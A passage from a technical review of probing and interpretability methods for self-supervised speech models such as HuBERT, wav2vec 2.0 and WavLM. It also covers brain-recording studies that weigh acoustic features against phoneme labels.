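A more basic problem with the phoneme result is that even the best probes were right only 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the model, with 39 phonemes to choose from. Meng and colleagues got 88% from a linear probe on HuBERT, though on different recordings. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, always guessing the most common phoneme was right 11.6% of the time, and only four of the 24 models beat that. Something may have gone wrong with the labels, their alignment to the audio or the training of the probes. When accuracy is this close to guessing, noise largely determines where the curve peaks. Even if the probe results are sound, the phoneme difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for model size (p = 0.096), although the accent difference still is (p = 0.041).

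### Why the peak is not the site of the computation

Transformers and Conformers have skip connections, which add each block's result to its input instead of replacing it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the output of layer l is

h_l = h_{l−1} + u_l,

where u_l is the block's update. If layer 3 makes voicing easy to read, voicing stays easy to read at layers 4, 5 and 6 unless a later update obscures it. The profile rises up to layer 3 and then stays flat, and small random differences decide which of the later layers has the highest score.

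Accuracy can peak in a later layer than the one where most of the improvement happens. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, HuBERT's first transformer layer accounts for more than half of the rise in phoneme accuracy between the last convolutional layer and the later layers where accuracy is highest.

The peak layer is even less reliable when probe accuracy is close to 100%. In the comparison of Transformers and Conformers, the best gender probe was more than 95% accurate in 14 of the 24 models. At that level, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can move the peak by several layers. The first layer whose score is within the margin of error of the maximum is a more stable summary than the peak layer.

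The location of the peak also depends on the choice of measure. Layers 13 to 17 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model are a low point for phones but part of the high plateau for words. Pooling may be one reason. If attention spreads the evidence for a phone over the surrounding frames, averaging over the middle third of the phone will miss some of it, while averaging over the whole word may not. Pasad and colleagues call this spreading de-localization and note that it could explain any drop in their curves. Masking also affects the results. The last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 often break the trend of the layers below them, but this stopped when the researchers masked stretches of the audio and analysed only the masked frames. The last two layers then held more phone and word information than before, and the other layers held less.

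The order of the peaks also doesn't establish which information the network derives from which. De Heer Kloots and colleagues leave open whether the final layers of a second-round HuBERT use higher-level information from earlier layers to encode lower-level units, such as phones. This would reverse the usual account, in which networks build higher-level information from lower-level units.

### The gain over the layer before

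A more direct measure of what a layer contributes is how much it improves a prediction when the probe already has the layer before it:

G_l = Perf([h_{l−1}; h_l]) − Perf([h_{l−1}; 0]).

This is conditional probing with the previous layer as the baseline. The skip connection adds the block's update u_l to the previous layer's output, so a linear probe given both layers can recover u_l by subtraction. G_l therefore measures what the update contributes, though only approximately in models that rescale the sum afterwards.

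In this invented profile for phoneme accuracy, the fourth layer has the highest score.

| Layer | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the layer before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | | |
| 1 | 70% | 71% | 25 points |
| 2 | 83% | 84% | 14 points |
| 3 | 86% | 87% | 4 points |
| 4 | 87% | 87% | 1 point |
| 5 | 84% | 89% | 2 points |

The fourth layer adds only 1 point. The fifth adds 2 points of new information but makes some of the old information harder to read, so it looks like a decline. Most of the change happens in the first two layers, far from the peak.

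If layer 3 discards something and layer 5 recomputes it, the gain at layer 5 counts it a second time. Giving the probe all the earlier layers can prevent this, but by layer 12 of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model the probe would receive more than 9,000 numbers per frame, so the earlier layers need compressing first. Overfitting can also hide the small gains between neighbouring layers, so a time-shifted copy of the layer is a better placeholder than zeros.

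If a probe does better on one layer than on the layer before, that doesn't by itself show that the later layer computes more than simple acoustic features, because it could just have a better estimate of loudness. To find where the model goes beyond the spectrogram, the researcher adds the stacked log-mel frames to the inputs of the probes on both layers.

### Recoded in place or moved from other frames

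A gain at one frame can have two causes. The layer may have recoded a property that the frame already contained in a form the probe couldn't use, or attention may have copied the property from a different frame where it was readable.

In "apply", a probe on a frame from the near-silent lip closure of the "p" may fail to identify the consonant at layer 3 and succeed at layer 4. Layer 4 might have computed the consonant's identity from a faint trace in that frame. But the burst comes only a few frames later, and if a probe can already identify the consonant there at layer 3, layer 4 may only have moved that information to the earlier frame.

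Pasad and colleagues attribute increases in their curves to context from other frames. Recoding information already in the frame can also raise the scores, because CCA and clustering detect only information in particular forms. If these methods measured all the information in a frame, the data-processing inequality would imply that any increase came from other frames.

A researcher can separate the two causes by comparing the layer with two baselines. The first probes the previous layer at the same frame, and the second adds neighbouring frames, say five on each side. If the layer's gain over the first baseline disappears against the second, the property was already readable nearby and the layer only moved it. If the gain remains, the layer recoded the property, combined evidence in a way that a linear probe can't, or moved the property from outside the window. Eleven frames of 768 units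 make 8,448 inputs, so these inputs also need compression.

Measuring within a block can also help locate the change. An ordinary transformer block first applies attention, which mixes frames, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each frame separately. If a property is easier to read from the feed-forward network's output than from its input, the network must have recoded information already in the frame. A gain across attention is harder to interpret, because averaging over context can also make a property easier to read. In a Conformer, the researcher also has to measure before and after the convolution, since it mixes frames too.

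### Varying the time window

How far a layer can move information depends on how much surrounding sound affects its output. Besides cutting recordings short, Meng and colleagues calculated how strongly a tiny change in each input frame would affect the layer's output at a given frame. They summarised the result as

contextualization = 1 − (influence of the frame itself) / (total influence of all frames).

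In HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, the amount of context in each layer's representations rose from layer 1 to about layer 7 and then levelled off. Phone errors fell steadily from the first layer, but word errors stayed high for the first few layers and fell only after enough context had accumulated. Gains above layer 7 are therefore less likely to come from a widening context, although attention can still move information within the existing window.

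*Bigger is not Always Better* (Robertson and Dunbar, 2023) controlled how much context a self-supervised model could use during training and testing. The model's representations distinguished phones best with about 40 milliseconds of preceding sound and became substantially worse beyond about 320 milliseconds.

In *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021) changed the context around speech segments without shortening the input. They used segments of 23 durations, from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds, and joined the segments of each duration in two different random orders, so every segment occurred twice with different speech around it. If a unit responds only to sound within the segment, at some moment its response will be the same both times. They correlated the two sets of responses across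 segments and defined the unit's integration window as the shortest duration at which the correlation reached 0.75.

One test used DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser with two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers. The median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer to 592 in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy, the medians for the recurrent layers were all between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training shortened the windows in the early layers and lengthened them in the later ones, so the increase across layers wasn't built into the architecture.

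A long window could still belong to a simple acoustic average over half a second. To test for this, the researchers stretched or compressed the speech by 20% without changing its pitch, and calculated

adaptation = (new window / old window − 1) / (new duration / old duration − 1).

If a unit's window stays at 200 milliseconds when the speech is stretched by 20%, the unit's adaptation is 0. If the window grows to 240 milliseconds, in proportion to the phones and words, its adaptation is 1. For stretched speech, the median adaptation rose from 0.19 in the first recurrent layer to 0.84 in the third. For compressed speech, it rose from 0.21 to 0.63 between the same layers. In the untrained network, it stayed near 0 throughout.

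The change between those two layers is better evidence of a new kind of processing than a peak in a profile, because no filter with a fixed time span would behave this way. It doesn't prove that the later units represent phonemes or words, since a unit that collected sound from one jump in energy to the next would also adapt to the speed of speech. Keshishian and colleagues found weaker adaptation in a purely convolutional network and did not test any network with attention, so the result may not carry over to wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper. It also may not carry over to people. *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues, 2025) reports windows tied to absolute time in the brain's auditory areas.

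## Tests that separate sound structure from acoustic similarity

In ordinary speech, an [s] nearly always comes with its hiss, so a regression on natural recordings can't show which of the two a unit responds to. An experimenter can separate them by playing a model the same sound in two contexts that call for different interpretations. If a layer's response to the sound changes, the acoustics of the sound itself can't explain the change. Another approach is to predict a pattern that acoustic similarity seems unlikely to produce, such as a single direction for voicing that works for every consonant. Results from both designs are harder to explain by acoustics alone than a high probe score is, but some studies of each kind have still left acoustic explanations open.

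### An ambiguous sound after "t" and after "s"

English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". In an experiment by Massaro and Cohen, listeners more often heard a sound between [l] and [r] as [r] after a "t" and as [l] after an "s". *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) tested wav2vec 2.0 for the same bias.

They took the syllables "lih" and "rih" from two synthetic voices, put a "t", an "s" or a "v" in front, and morphed each pair from [l] to [r] in 11 steps. They then averaged a layer's output over the ambiguous sound X and compared it with the two ends of the series:

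sim(X, R) = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L)).

Here D is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (lists of numbers) and equals 1 when they point the same way. If X is 0.1 from the [r] end and 0.3 from the [l] end, its similarity to [r] is 0.75.

In the final layer of a version fine-tuned for transcription, the preference switched to [r] at step 4 after "t" but only at step 6 after "s". This difference between the contexts appeared around the fourth of the 12 transformer layers and was largest for the most ambiguous sounds, as in people. A version trained only on unlabelled speech showed a weaker difference from layer 4 or 5 onward. A random-weight copy and a model trained on 600 hours of non-speech sounds showed no clear difference.

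Those controls matter because a context effect needn't involve language. In any system that adapts to recent sound, a burst of high-frequency noise might change the response to the next sound. The untrained copy makes it unlikely that the architecture alone produces the bias, and the non-speech model makes it unlikely that training on just any audio is enough. But the bias could still come from a regularity of sound rather than a rule about phonemes, because English speech contains many bursts like [t] followed by resonances like those of [r]. Testing a model trained on Serbian, which has words beginning with both "sr" and "tl", would at least show whether the bias depends on English.

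The experiment was also small, with two voices and one pair of consonants. When the researchers summarised each layer by its largest difference between contexts, the untrained and non-speech models also had high values because of noise. They call the work exploratory and draw no general conclusion about self-supervised models.

### The same measure on Mandarin tones

A larger follow-up, *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026), found less. Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart. The third tone is low and falling, and the fourth falls from a high start. After a syllable that ends high, the third tone also starts high and resembles a fourth. Listeners compensate for this, so they hear an ambiguous syllable more often as the third tone after a high ending and more often as the fourth after a low one. The study altered the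 pitch of recordings by 40 speakers to make about 13,700 series of 14 steps between the two tones.

They applied the similarity measure above to a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 1,000 hours of unlabelled Mandarin. The preceding tone made no difference at any layer. After fine-tuning on 178 hours of transcribed speech, the later layers showed a small shift, but it didn't match listeners' pattern across the preceding tones.

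Kirby and colleagues got a different result when they trained linear probes to tell the two tones apart. The preceding tone affected the probes' decisions even in the model without fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a probe can use a direction with little variance, which hardly affects cosine similarity. However, on syllables played in isolation, the probes never produced the clear switch from one tone to the other that listeners show. This may be because the researchers had trained them on syllables from whole utterances.

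The bias that de Heer Kloots and Zuidema found is therefore not a general property of self-supervised speech models, at least by their measure. Kirby and colleagues suggest that tone may be harder because pitch also varies with the speaker, the intonation and the neighbouring consonants. They also describe a 2024 study by Pouw and colleagues on assimilation, where a sound changes to resemble its neighbour, as when "ten bikes" is pronounced "tem bikes". In that study, a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for English transcription undid such changes more often where English allows them.

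### Words that sound the same

French "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound identical, so a speech recogniser has to work out the spelling from another word, such as the article "le" or "les". In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings of this kind that five recognisers had all transcribed correctly. To find where the article affects the noun, they stopped the article's frames from contributing to a layer's attention and measured how much the noun's frames changed.

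The article contributed most at layers 10, 12 and 15 of XLSR-53, a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 53 languages and fine-tuned on French. A linear probe on the noun's frames also became much better at distinguishing singular from plural around layer 10. In an untrained copy of the model, the article's contribution was low at every layer.

Whisper resolves the spelling mostly in its decoder, which can use the article it has already written, so a study of the encoder alone would miss most of this process. Silencing the article in the audio barely reduced Whisper's confidence in the correct noun, but hiding the written article reduced it a lot. Probes on the decoder were almost perfect, but they also did very well on a decoder with random weights. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that those probes just detected the written word, so their success is not evidence of grammar.

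The XLSR-53 result is good evidence that information moves from the article to the noun, but weaker evidence that the noun's frames represent number. Attention may only have copied the vowel of "les" into those frames, and a probe could read "plural" from that vowel. The collection also contains 257 sentences in which a pronoun determines the spelling of a verb. A probe trained on articles and nouns and tested on these pronouns and verbs would be less likely to succeed just by reading a copied vowel.

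De Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) tested models on Dutch homophones without training a probe. They compared three recorded words with the same phonetic transcription, two of which were also spelled the same. A layer succeeded if its representations of those two were more similar to each other than one of them was to the third, which would happen half the time by chance. The models trained on speech did better than one trained on non-speech sounds. The researchers caution that speakers may pronounce homophones slightly differently, so the score may partly reflect acoustic detail. The comparison with the non-speech model doesn't rule this out, because training on speech may make a network more sensitive to such detail.

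Splicing one recording of a word into two sentences would give two copies with the same waveform. Wav2vec 2.0's convolutional output should be almost identical for them, apart from the edges and the overall rescaling. Any larger difference in the transformer layers would have to come from the surrounding words.

### Sounds that match a recording on simple features

An experimenter can keep only a sound's simple features fixed and let everything else change. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, developed this method for brain scans. They started with noise and adjusted it step by step until it matched a natural recording on a bank of filters similar to the Gabor filters used as a baseline for speech models.

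For each filter, they matched the histogram of its output over the recording but not the order in which the values occurred. A matched version of speech keeps roughly the same balance of frequencies and rates of change, but has no recognisable phonemes. Suppose that a brain area's average response to a sound is

v = Σ z_k a_k,

where a_k is the average over time of some function of filter k's output, and z_k is that filter's weight. The natural and matched sounds then have the same a_k for every filter, so they must produce the same response, whatever the weights are. The researcher doesn't have to fit a regression, and correlations between features in natural sounds can't distort the result.

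The study used 36 natural sounds and scored the mismatch from 0, for identical responses, to about 1, for responses no more alike than those to unrelated sounds. The mismatch was close to 0 in primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area for hearing, and approached 1 in some places farther away. A regression on the same filters predicted the responses fairly well in both regions, so it overestimated how much the filters could explain. *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* (2021) repeated the comparison in ferrets. At one example location in each species, both outside the primary area, the mismatch was 0.13 in a ferret and 0.67 in a human.

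The method is easy to apply to a speech model. The researcher plays both versions of each sound to the network, averages each unit's activation over the recording, and computes the mismatch at each layer. A high mismatch shows that a layer does more than add up functions of single filters, but not that it computes anything linguistic. The matched sounds don't preserve how often two filters are active together, so a unit that responds only when both are active can produce a mismatch, and a network with random weights could easily contain such a unit.

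The same sounds should therefore also go through an untrained copy of the network. A network trained on non-speech sounds would be another useful control, because the matched sounds are unlike anything in a speech model's training data and may produce unusual responses for that reason alone.

### Phonological analogies

The analogy test in *[b] = [d]*, by Choi and colleagues, checks whether [d] − [t] + [p] is close to [b] in unaltered natural speech.

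Choi and colleagues found their analogies with PanPhon, a database that describes phones by features such as voiced, nasal and rounded. Four phones qualify if the first two differ in exactly the same features as the last two. After the researchers had dropped phones with fewer than 50 examples, TIMIT provided 236 sets of four and VoxAngeles, the collection from 95 other languages, provided 468. Written out, the criterion for success is

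cos([b], another phone) < cos([b], [d] − [t] + [p]) < cos([b], another [b]).

Each term is an average over 1,000 random draws of recorded phones, and the differences must exceed the margins of error. The table shows the success rate at each model's best layer.

| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |
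| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| MFCCs, phones cut out first | 67% | 50% |

On English, HuBERT and WavLM did best in their last layer, while wav2vec 2.0 did best in its middle layers. The layer profiles for phones and words show a similar pattern.

About two thirds of the analogies from other languages include a phone that English lacks, so WavLM's 93% can't come from a stored list of English phonemes. The result is easier to explain if the directions correspond to physical properties that languages share, such as the timing of voicing. That would be a real regularity in the model, but closer to acoustics than to phonemes. HuBERT's large drop is harder to interpret because WavLM trained on more varied speech and also learned to remove noise, and the study doesn't show which of these differences matters.

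### Passing the test without a voicing direction

To pass, the analogy's result only has to be closer to [b] than an arbitrary other phone is, and that phone is often a vowel or an [s]. Both [p] and [d] are much more like [b] than a vowel or an [s] is, so a combination of them may pass because they generally resemble [b].

An invented example shows that this can happen. In both representations below, two recordings of [b] have a similarity of 0.80, and [b] has a similarity of 0.60 to both [p] and [d]. In the first, every pair of different stops has a similarity of 0.60, and the change from [p] to [b] is perpendicular to the change from [t] to [d], so voicing has no common direction. In the second, the two changes are identical apart from random variation between recordings.

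| Compared with [b] | No voicing direction | Shared voicing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Another [b] | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| [d] − [t] + [p] | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| [p] alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average other phone | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both representations meet the criterion. Comparing the analogy's result with [p] alone distinguishes them, because the arithmetic moves [p] closer to [b] only when voicing has a shared direction. The study does not report this comparison, so its success rates are weaker evidence for phonological arithmetic than they appear.

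An analysis in the paper's appendix answers much of this objection. It compares the change from [p] to [b] directly with the change from [t] to [d], and tests whether correctly paired changes are more alike than shuffled ones. The first invented representation would score no better than chance on this test. The speech models still did better than the spectral features, so they probably have shared directions. But the test could use only 36 of the 236 English sets. Its scores also varied less with depth than in the main analysis, and typically peaked at intermediate layers, with no sudden rise at the end. The claim that HuBERT and WavLM organise phones best in their last layer therefore depends on the choice of measure.

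### Handicaps of the spectral baselines

Cosine similarity can hide differences between vectors when one number in each is much larger than the rest. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although their second numbers have opposite signs. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. MFCCs are prone to this problem because the first coefficient reflects overall energy and is often much larger than the others. That would explain why the MFCC similarities in this test were all close to 1.

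The later layers of wav2vec 2.0 have the same problem, and the researchers think this lowered the model's success rate. Some of the gap between wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM may therefore be due to the measure rather than to what the models represent. A simple check would be to centre and rescale all the representations, from both the models and the spectral features, before comparing them.

Averaging the MFCCs over each phone, with no deltas, also removed much of the timing information that separates [b] from [p]. A fairer baseline would include neighbouring frames and separate averages for the beginning, middle and end of the phone.

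Even with a fair baseline, success wouldn't show that training had produced the pattern. Voicing adds low-frequency energy to many consonants, so the sound already contains part of a shared direction. If [b] − [p] equals [d] − [t] in the input to any linear layer, even one with random weights, the same is true of its output. Choi and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network. They show that fine-tuning a model to recognise phones raised its success rate at nearly every layer, but they would need to test a copy with random weights to establish how much it could achieve with no training.

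### Turning the directions back into sound

Choi and colleagues added directions for eight features, including voicing, to WavLM's final layer and converted the result back to sound. They computed each direction by subtracting the average representation of phones without the feature from the average of phones with it. They added different amounts of each direction to one phone in each of 3,000 utterances.

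All eight directions changed the sound as phonetics predicts, and the changes were mostly gradual. Adding the lip-rounding direction to the vowel of "see" lowered its resonances, even though English has no rounded version of that vowel. Adding the nasal direction to [b] weakened the burst as the lips open and introduced a low murmur. Directions computed from other languages worked similarly.

The gradual changes suggest that WavLM represents degrees of voicing or rounding, not only whether each is present. They also make it more plausible that WavLM is representing simple acoustic features, since the researchers measured success by acoustic quantities such as resonance frequencies. The nasal example is stronger evidence of something more complex because one direction changed two separate cues together. But the converter had learned from natural speech, so it may have supplied one cue when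 it received the other.

The same procedure with MFCCs had almost no consistent effect. This is surprising because adding high-frequency energy to MFCCs should, almost by definition, make a consonant hiss more. The directions may have been too small compared with the other variation in the MFCCs, or the converter may not have used them. The study used only one type of converter, so this result isn't good evidence that MFCCs lack the structure.

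### Neighbouring phones in separate directions

A month later, the same five researchers looked for analogies in single frames (*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*). The middle frame of a phone did about as well as an average over the whole phone, and often better, so the averaging can't have created the analogies in the speech models. The middle frame also supported some analogies about the previous and next phones, especially in later layers, but almost none about phones two places away.

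If one frame represents three phones, the model needs a way to keep their features apart. The researchers computed a voicing direction for each position. For the previous phone it is

v₋₁ = average(frames after a voiced phone) − average(frames after a voiceless phone).

In WavLM's last layer, directions for different positions (the current phone or a neighbour) were nearly perpendicular, so a change along one hardly affects the others. The directions within each position were related to one another in much the same way. For example, high and low vowels had roughly opposite directions whether the vowel was the current phone or a neighbour. The positions were also largely separate in other layers and models.

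Perpendicular directions are weak evidence by themselves, because two random directions in a space of 1,024 units typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in absolute value. The repeated pattern within positions also partly results from how the directions are computed. If every vowel were either high or low, the high and low directions would be exact opposites even in random data, because each is the same subtraction in reverse. Computing the directions separately on two halves of the recordings would show which are reliable.

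A simple acoustic memory would also produce perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer stored the spectra of the previous, current and next stretches of sound side by side. The voicing of the previous and current sounds would then affect separate blocks of numbers, so their directions would be perpendicular. The study doesn't rule out this explanation, because its spectral baselines didn't stack frames and it reports no results from an untrained network.

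The best evidence against a simple memory is how WavLM's frames change at phone boundaries. When a voiced phone follows a voiceless one, the frames resemble the direction for "the next phone is voiced" before the boundary and the direction for "the current phone is voiced" after it. On average, the curves for these two similarities crossed at the boundary that human annotators had marked, and a plot of a full sentence showed many step-like changes near boundaries.

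A crossing could still occur at the boundary only because the sound changes there. Comparing short and long phones would be a stricter test. If the "next phone voiced" signal always reflected the sound 100 milliseconds ahead, it would stop 100 milliseconds before the voiced phone ended. That would be 40 milliseconds before the start of a 60-millisecond phone, but 60 milliseconds after the start of a 160-millisecond phone. If the model tracks phones, the signal should fall at the start of both.

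## What brain recordings show about acoustic explanations

By 2019, researchers had found in several studies that adding phoneme labels to a spectrogram improves predictions of brain responses to speech, and had taken this as evidence that the brain converts sound into phonemes. Daube, Ince and Gross (2019), in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, replicated the improvement and then got a larger one from a feature that only measures increases in energy. Later studies with stronger baselines still report signs of phoneme-level processing. This also matters for speech models because researchers use the match between a layer and a brain region as evidence about what the layer computes.

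### Acoustic onsets against phoneme labels

Daube and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, to record 24 people listening to a story of about an hour. From the recordings, they estimated the activity at one location in the auditory cortex of each hemisphere, then predicted it from features of the speech with the same kind of regression as an encoding probe. Because the brain takes time to respond, the regression gives each feature a separate weight for each delay in a range. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity on held-out parts of the story.

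The main comparisons all start from a log-mel spectrogram with 31 bands and add other features to it. The articulatory labels have 23 columns, one for each property, such as voicing or tongue position. Each column is 1 at the start of every phoneme that has the property and 0 everywhere else. The phoneme onsets have one column, which marks when each phoneme starts but not which phoneme it is. Both come from a transcript aligned with the recording. The acoustic onsets have one column per band and need no transcript.

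| Added to the spectrogram | Columns added | Gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme onsets | 1 | 0.0081 |
| Articulatory labels | 23 | 0.0093 |
| Gabor filters | 455 | 0.0098 |
| Acoustic onsets | 31 | about 0.0166 |
| Acoustic onsets and articulatory labels | 54 | about 0.0179 |

(The last two gains are sums of differences that the paper reports separately.)

The phoneme onsets alone produced 87% of the gain from the articulatory labels, so most of that gain came from when phonemes start rather than which phonemes they are. The acoustic onsets outperformed the labels by 0.0073. Once the acoustic onsets were in the regression, the labels added only 0.0013. The estimated probability that this was an improvement at all was only 71%, compared with more than 99.9% for the labels' original gain over the spectrogram.

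This comparison was unusually fair to the baselines because an optimisation program chose the penalty and the range of delays separately for each set of features, and also adjusted the location in the brain. The main results also held for 13 other people recorded with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. In these recordings, the labels improved on the spectrogram by 0.0031, and the acoustic onsets beat the labels by a further 0.0045.

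The EEG results also depended on the details of the baseline. When Daube and colleagues used a spectrogram more like the one in the original EEG study, predictions got worse and the pattern of results changed. They traced the difference to the compression of loud sounds, which the logarithm in a log-mel spectrogram provides. Whether phoneme labels seem necessary can therefore depend on whether the baseline includes this compression.

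### Partial information decomposition

Two sets of predictions can correlate equally well with a response but be accurate at different moments. For example, the labels might predict responses to consonants well, while the acoustic onsets predict responses to vowels. Daube and colleagues checked for this using partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources give about a target into four parts.

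Let A be the prediction from acoustic features, L the prediction from labels, and r the recorded response. Then

I(A; r) = shared + unique to A

I(L; r) = shared + unique to L

I(A, L; r) = shared + unique to A + unique to L + synergy.

Synergy is information that only the two sources together provide. For example, r could be 1 when exactly one of A and L is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of A and L are equally common, neither source alone provides any information about r, but together they determine it.

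Variance partitioning can't separate synergy from shared information, which is why its shared part can be negative. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

I(A; r) + I(L; r) − I(A, L; r) = shared − synergy,

so the sum only reveals the difference between them. Suppose that A gives 0.10 bits about the response, L gives 0.09 bits, and the two together give 0.11 bits. The difference is then 0.08 bits, but the shared part could be 0.080 with no synergy or 0.085 with 0.005 bits of synergy. In the first case L contributes 0.010 unique bits, and in the second only 0.005.

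With three equations and four unknowns, researchers have to add a definition of shared information, and more than one exists. Daube and colleagues chose one that works moment by moment. It counts information as shared only where both predictions make the recorded value more likely, or both make it less likely, and where their contributions overlap. Two models that are right at different moments would therefore share very little, as this comparison requires.

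The researchers expressed the results as percentages of the information in the label-based prediction. About 99% of it was also in the prediction from acoustic onsets. About 1% was unique to the labels, with a margin of error that included zero, while another 7% was unique to the acoustic onsets. The Gabor filters replaced the labels less well, with 96% shared and 4% unique to each side. Synergy was negligible. The researchers tested the brain location that best suited the labels, which favored finding a unique contribution from them.

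The decomposition compares only the predictions of two linear models. If the brain used phoneme identity in a way that a weighted sum of labels can't capture, the label-based prediction would miss it, and so would the decomposition.

### Decoding phoneme classes from loudness

Other researchers had shown that brain responses reveal whether a phoneme is a vowel, a nasal such as [m], a plosive such as [b] or a fricative such as [s]. Daube and colleagues replicated this with about 34,600 phonemes. They then tried to recover the same four classes from the responses their regressions predicted.

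The predicted responses contained all the relevant information about the classes that the recorded ones did, even when they were predicted from the loudness envelope alone. Vowels are loud and plosives follow a near-silence, so any response that tracks loudness will differ between the classes. Decoding these classes successfully is therefore not evidence that the response encodes phonemes.

In a speech model, the same check would be to predict a layer's activations from the loudness envelope and train a linear probe on the prediction. That probe can't do better than a linear probe trained directly on the envelope at the same delays, so the loudness baseline makes this check unnecessary. The study is a good reason to include that baseline even for properties that seem mostly unrelated to loudness.

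Daube and colleagues showed that a gain over a spectrogram isn't enough to establish phoneme encoding. They don't claim to have shown that the brain lacks phonemes, and they accept that another analysis might isolate parts of the response where the labels do better than their best acoustic features.

### Two voices and attention

Teoh, Ahmed and Lalor (2022) reply most directly in *Attention Differentially Affects Acoustic and Phonetic Feature Encoding in a Multispeaker Environment*. They recorded EEG from 14 people who heard two audiobooks at once, one read by a woman and one by a man, and were asked to attend to one of them. Their baseline included phoneme onsets as well as the same kinds of spectrogram and acoustic onsets that Daube and colleagues used.

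For the attended voice, 19 phonetic features improved the prediction beyond all of these (p = 0.0076). A simple distinction between vowels and consonants, used in place of those features, made a smaller unique contribution. For the ignored voice, the phonetic features made no significant difference, but the evidence was too weak to conclude that they had no effect.

Teoh and colleagues think they found an effect because their listeners heard two very different voices, while Daube and colleagues used a single narrator. If every [b] sounded the same, a spectrogram and a phoneme label would predict the same responses. More variation between voices makes the two predictions easier to tell apart. But if the brain's response to sound is non-linear, one set of spectrogram weights may also fit two voices less well than one voice, and phoneme labels could then make up for some of the error.

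Teoh and colleagues' argument from attention is more persuasive. If the phonetic features were only a proxy for a missing acoustic feature, they should also help predict the brain's response to the ignored voice. This would not hold if attention strengthens the brain's response to the missing feature, a possibility they acknowledge.

Teoh and colleagues also used a fixed range of delays and a single penalty for all the features in a regression, whereas Daube and colleagues tuned both for each feature set. Acoustic onsets, the best feature in Daube and colleagues' 2019 study, made no significant unique contribution in Teoh and colleagues' study. It would be worth reanalysing the two-voice recordings with the more flexible method before deciding how much the second voice matters.

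### Languages that listeners don't understand

Another approach is to look for responses that depend on knowing a language. Tezcan, Weissbart and Martin, in *A tradeoff between acoustic and linguistic feature encoding in spoken language comprehension*, played Dutch and French stories to people who understood only the Dutch ones. They predicted brain responses from a spectrogram and acoustic onsets, then added phoneme onsets, surprisal (how unexpected a phoneme is given the word so far) and entropy (how uncertain the next phoneme is). The phoneme-level features improved the prediction more for Dutch than for French.

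The researchers say that this contradicts Daube and colleagues, and suggest that surprisal and entropy capture phoneme processing better than articulatory labels do. The contradiction is only partial, because the two studies tested different things. Articulatory labels test whether the response depends on which phoneme was heard, while surprisal tests whether it depends on what the listener expected. Those expectations require knowledge of words, but the listener doesn't necessarily process speech in units of phonemes. A listener who predicted whole syllables might produce a similar response.

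A reviewer objected that Dutch and French also sound different, and suggested testing French speakers on the same stories. The researchers answered that the acoustic features in the baseline already account for these differences and that controlling for the speaker didn't change the result. Their answer depends on how complete the baseline is, since any acoustic feature it lacks could still differ between the languages.

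*Linguistic structure and language familiarity sharpen phoneme encoding in the brain* (Tezcan, Ten Oever and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the design the reviewer wanted. Dutch speakers, and Mandarin speakers living in the Netherlands, heard synthetic speech in both languages. In one condition the syllables formed words, and in the other the same syllables came in random order. The sounds were therefore almost the same in both conditions, apart from the transitions between syllables.

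Phoneme features predicted responses to words better than responses to shuffled syllables. This advantage also appeared when listeners didn't understand the language, but only if they had been exposed to it, as the Mandarin speakers had been to Dutch. The acoustics of the stimulus can't easily explain this, because both groups heard the same sounds. The result suggests that listeners had learned something from experience, though what they learned could be familiar sequences of syllables.

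The study's claim that phoneme encoding is stronger in sentences than in word lists has less support. In Dutch, phoneme features improved prediction accuracy about equally in both. The difference appeared only in the size of the regression weights, and in Turkish the weights showed the opposite pattern shortly after each phoneme began. The baseline also had only eight frequency bands, compared with 31 in the 2019 study, so it may have left more acoustic detail for the phoneme features to explain.

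### One sound, two phonemes

In American English, the "t" of "writing" and the "d" of "riding" are usually the same sound, a quick tap of the tongue. Mai, Riès and colleagues used this overlap to separate phonemes from acoustics in *Acoustic and language-specific sources for phonemic abstraction from speech* (2024). They analysed recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of nine patients who listened to conversations.

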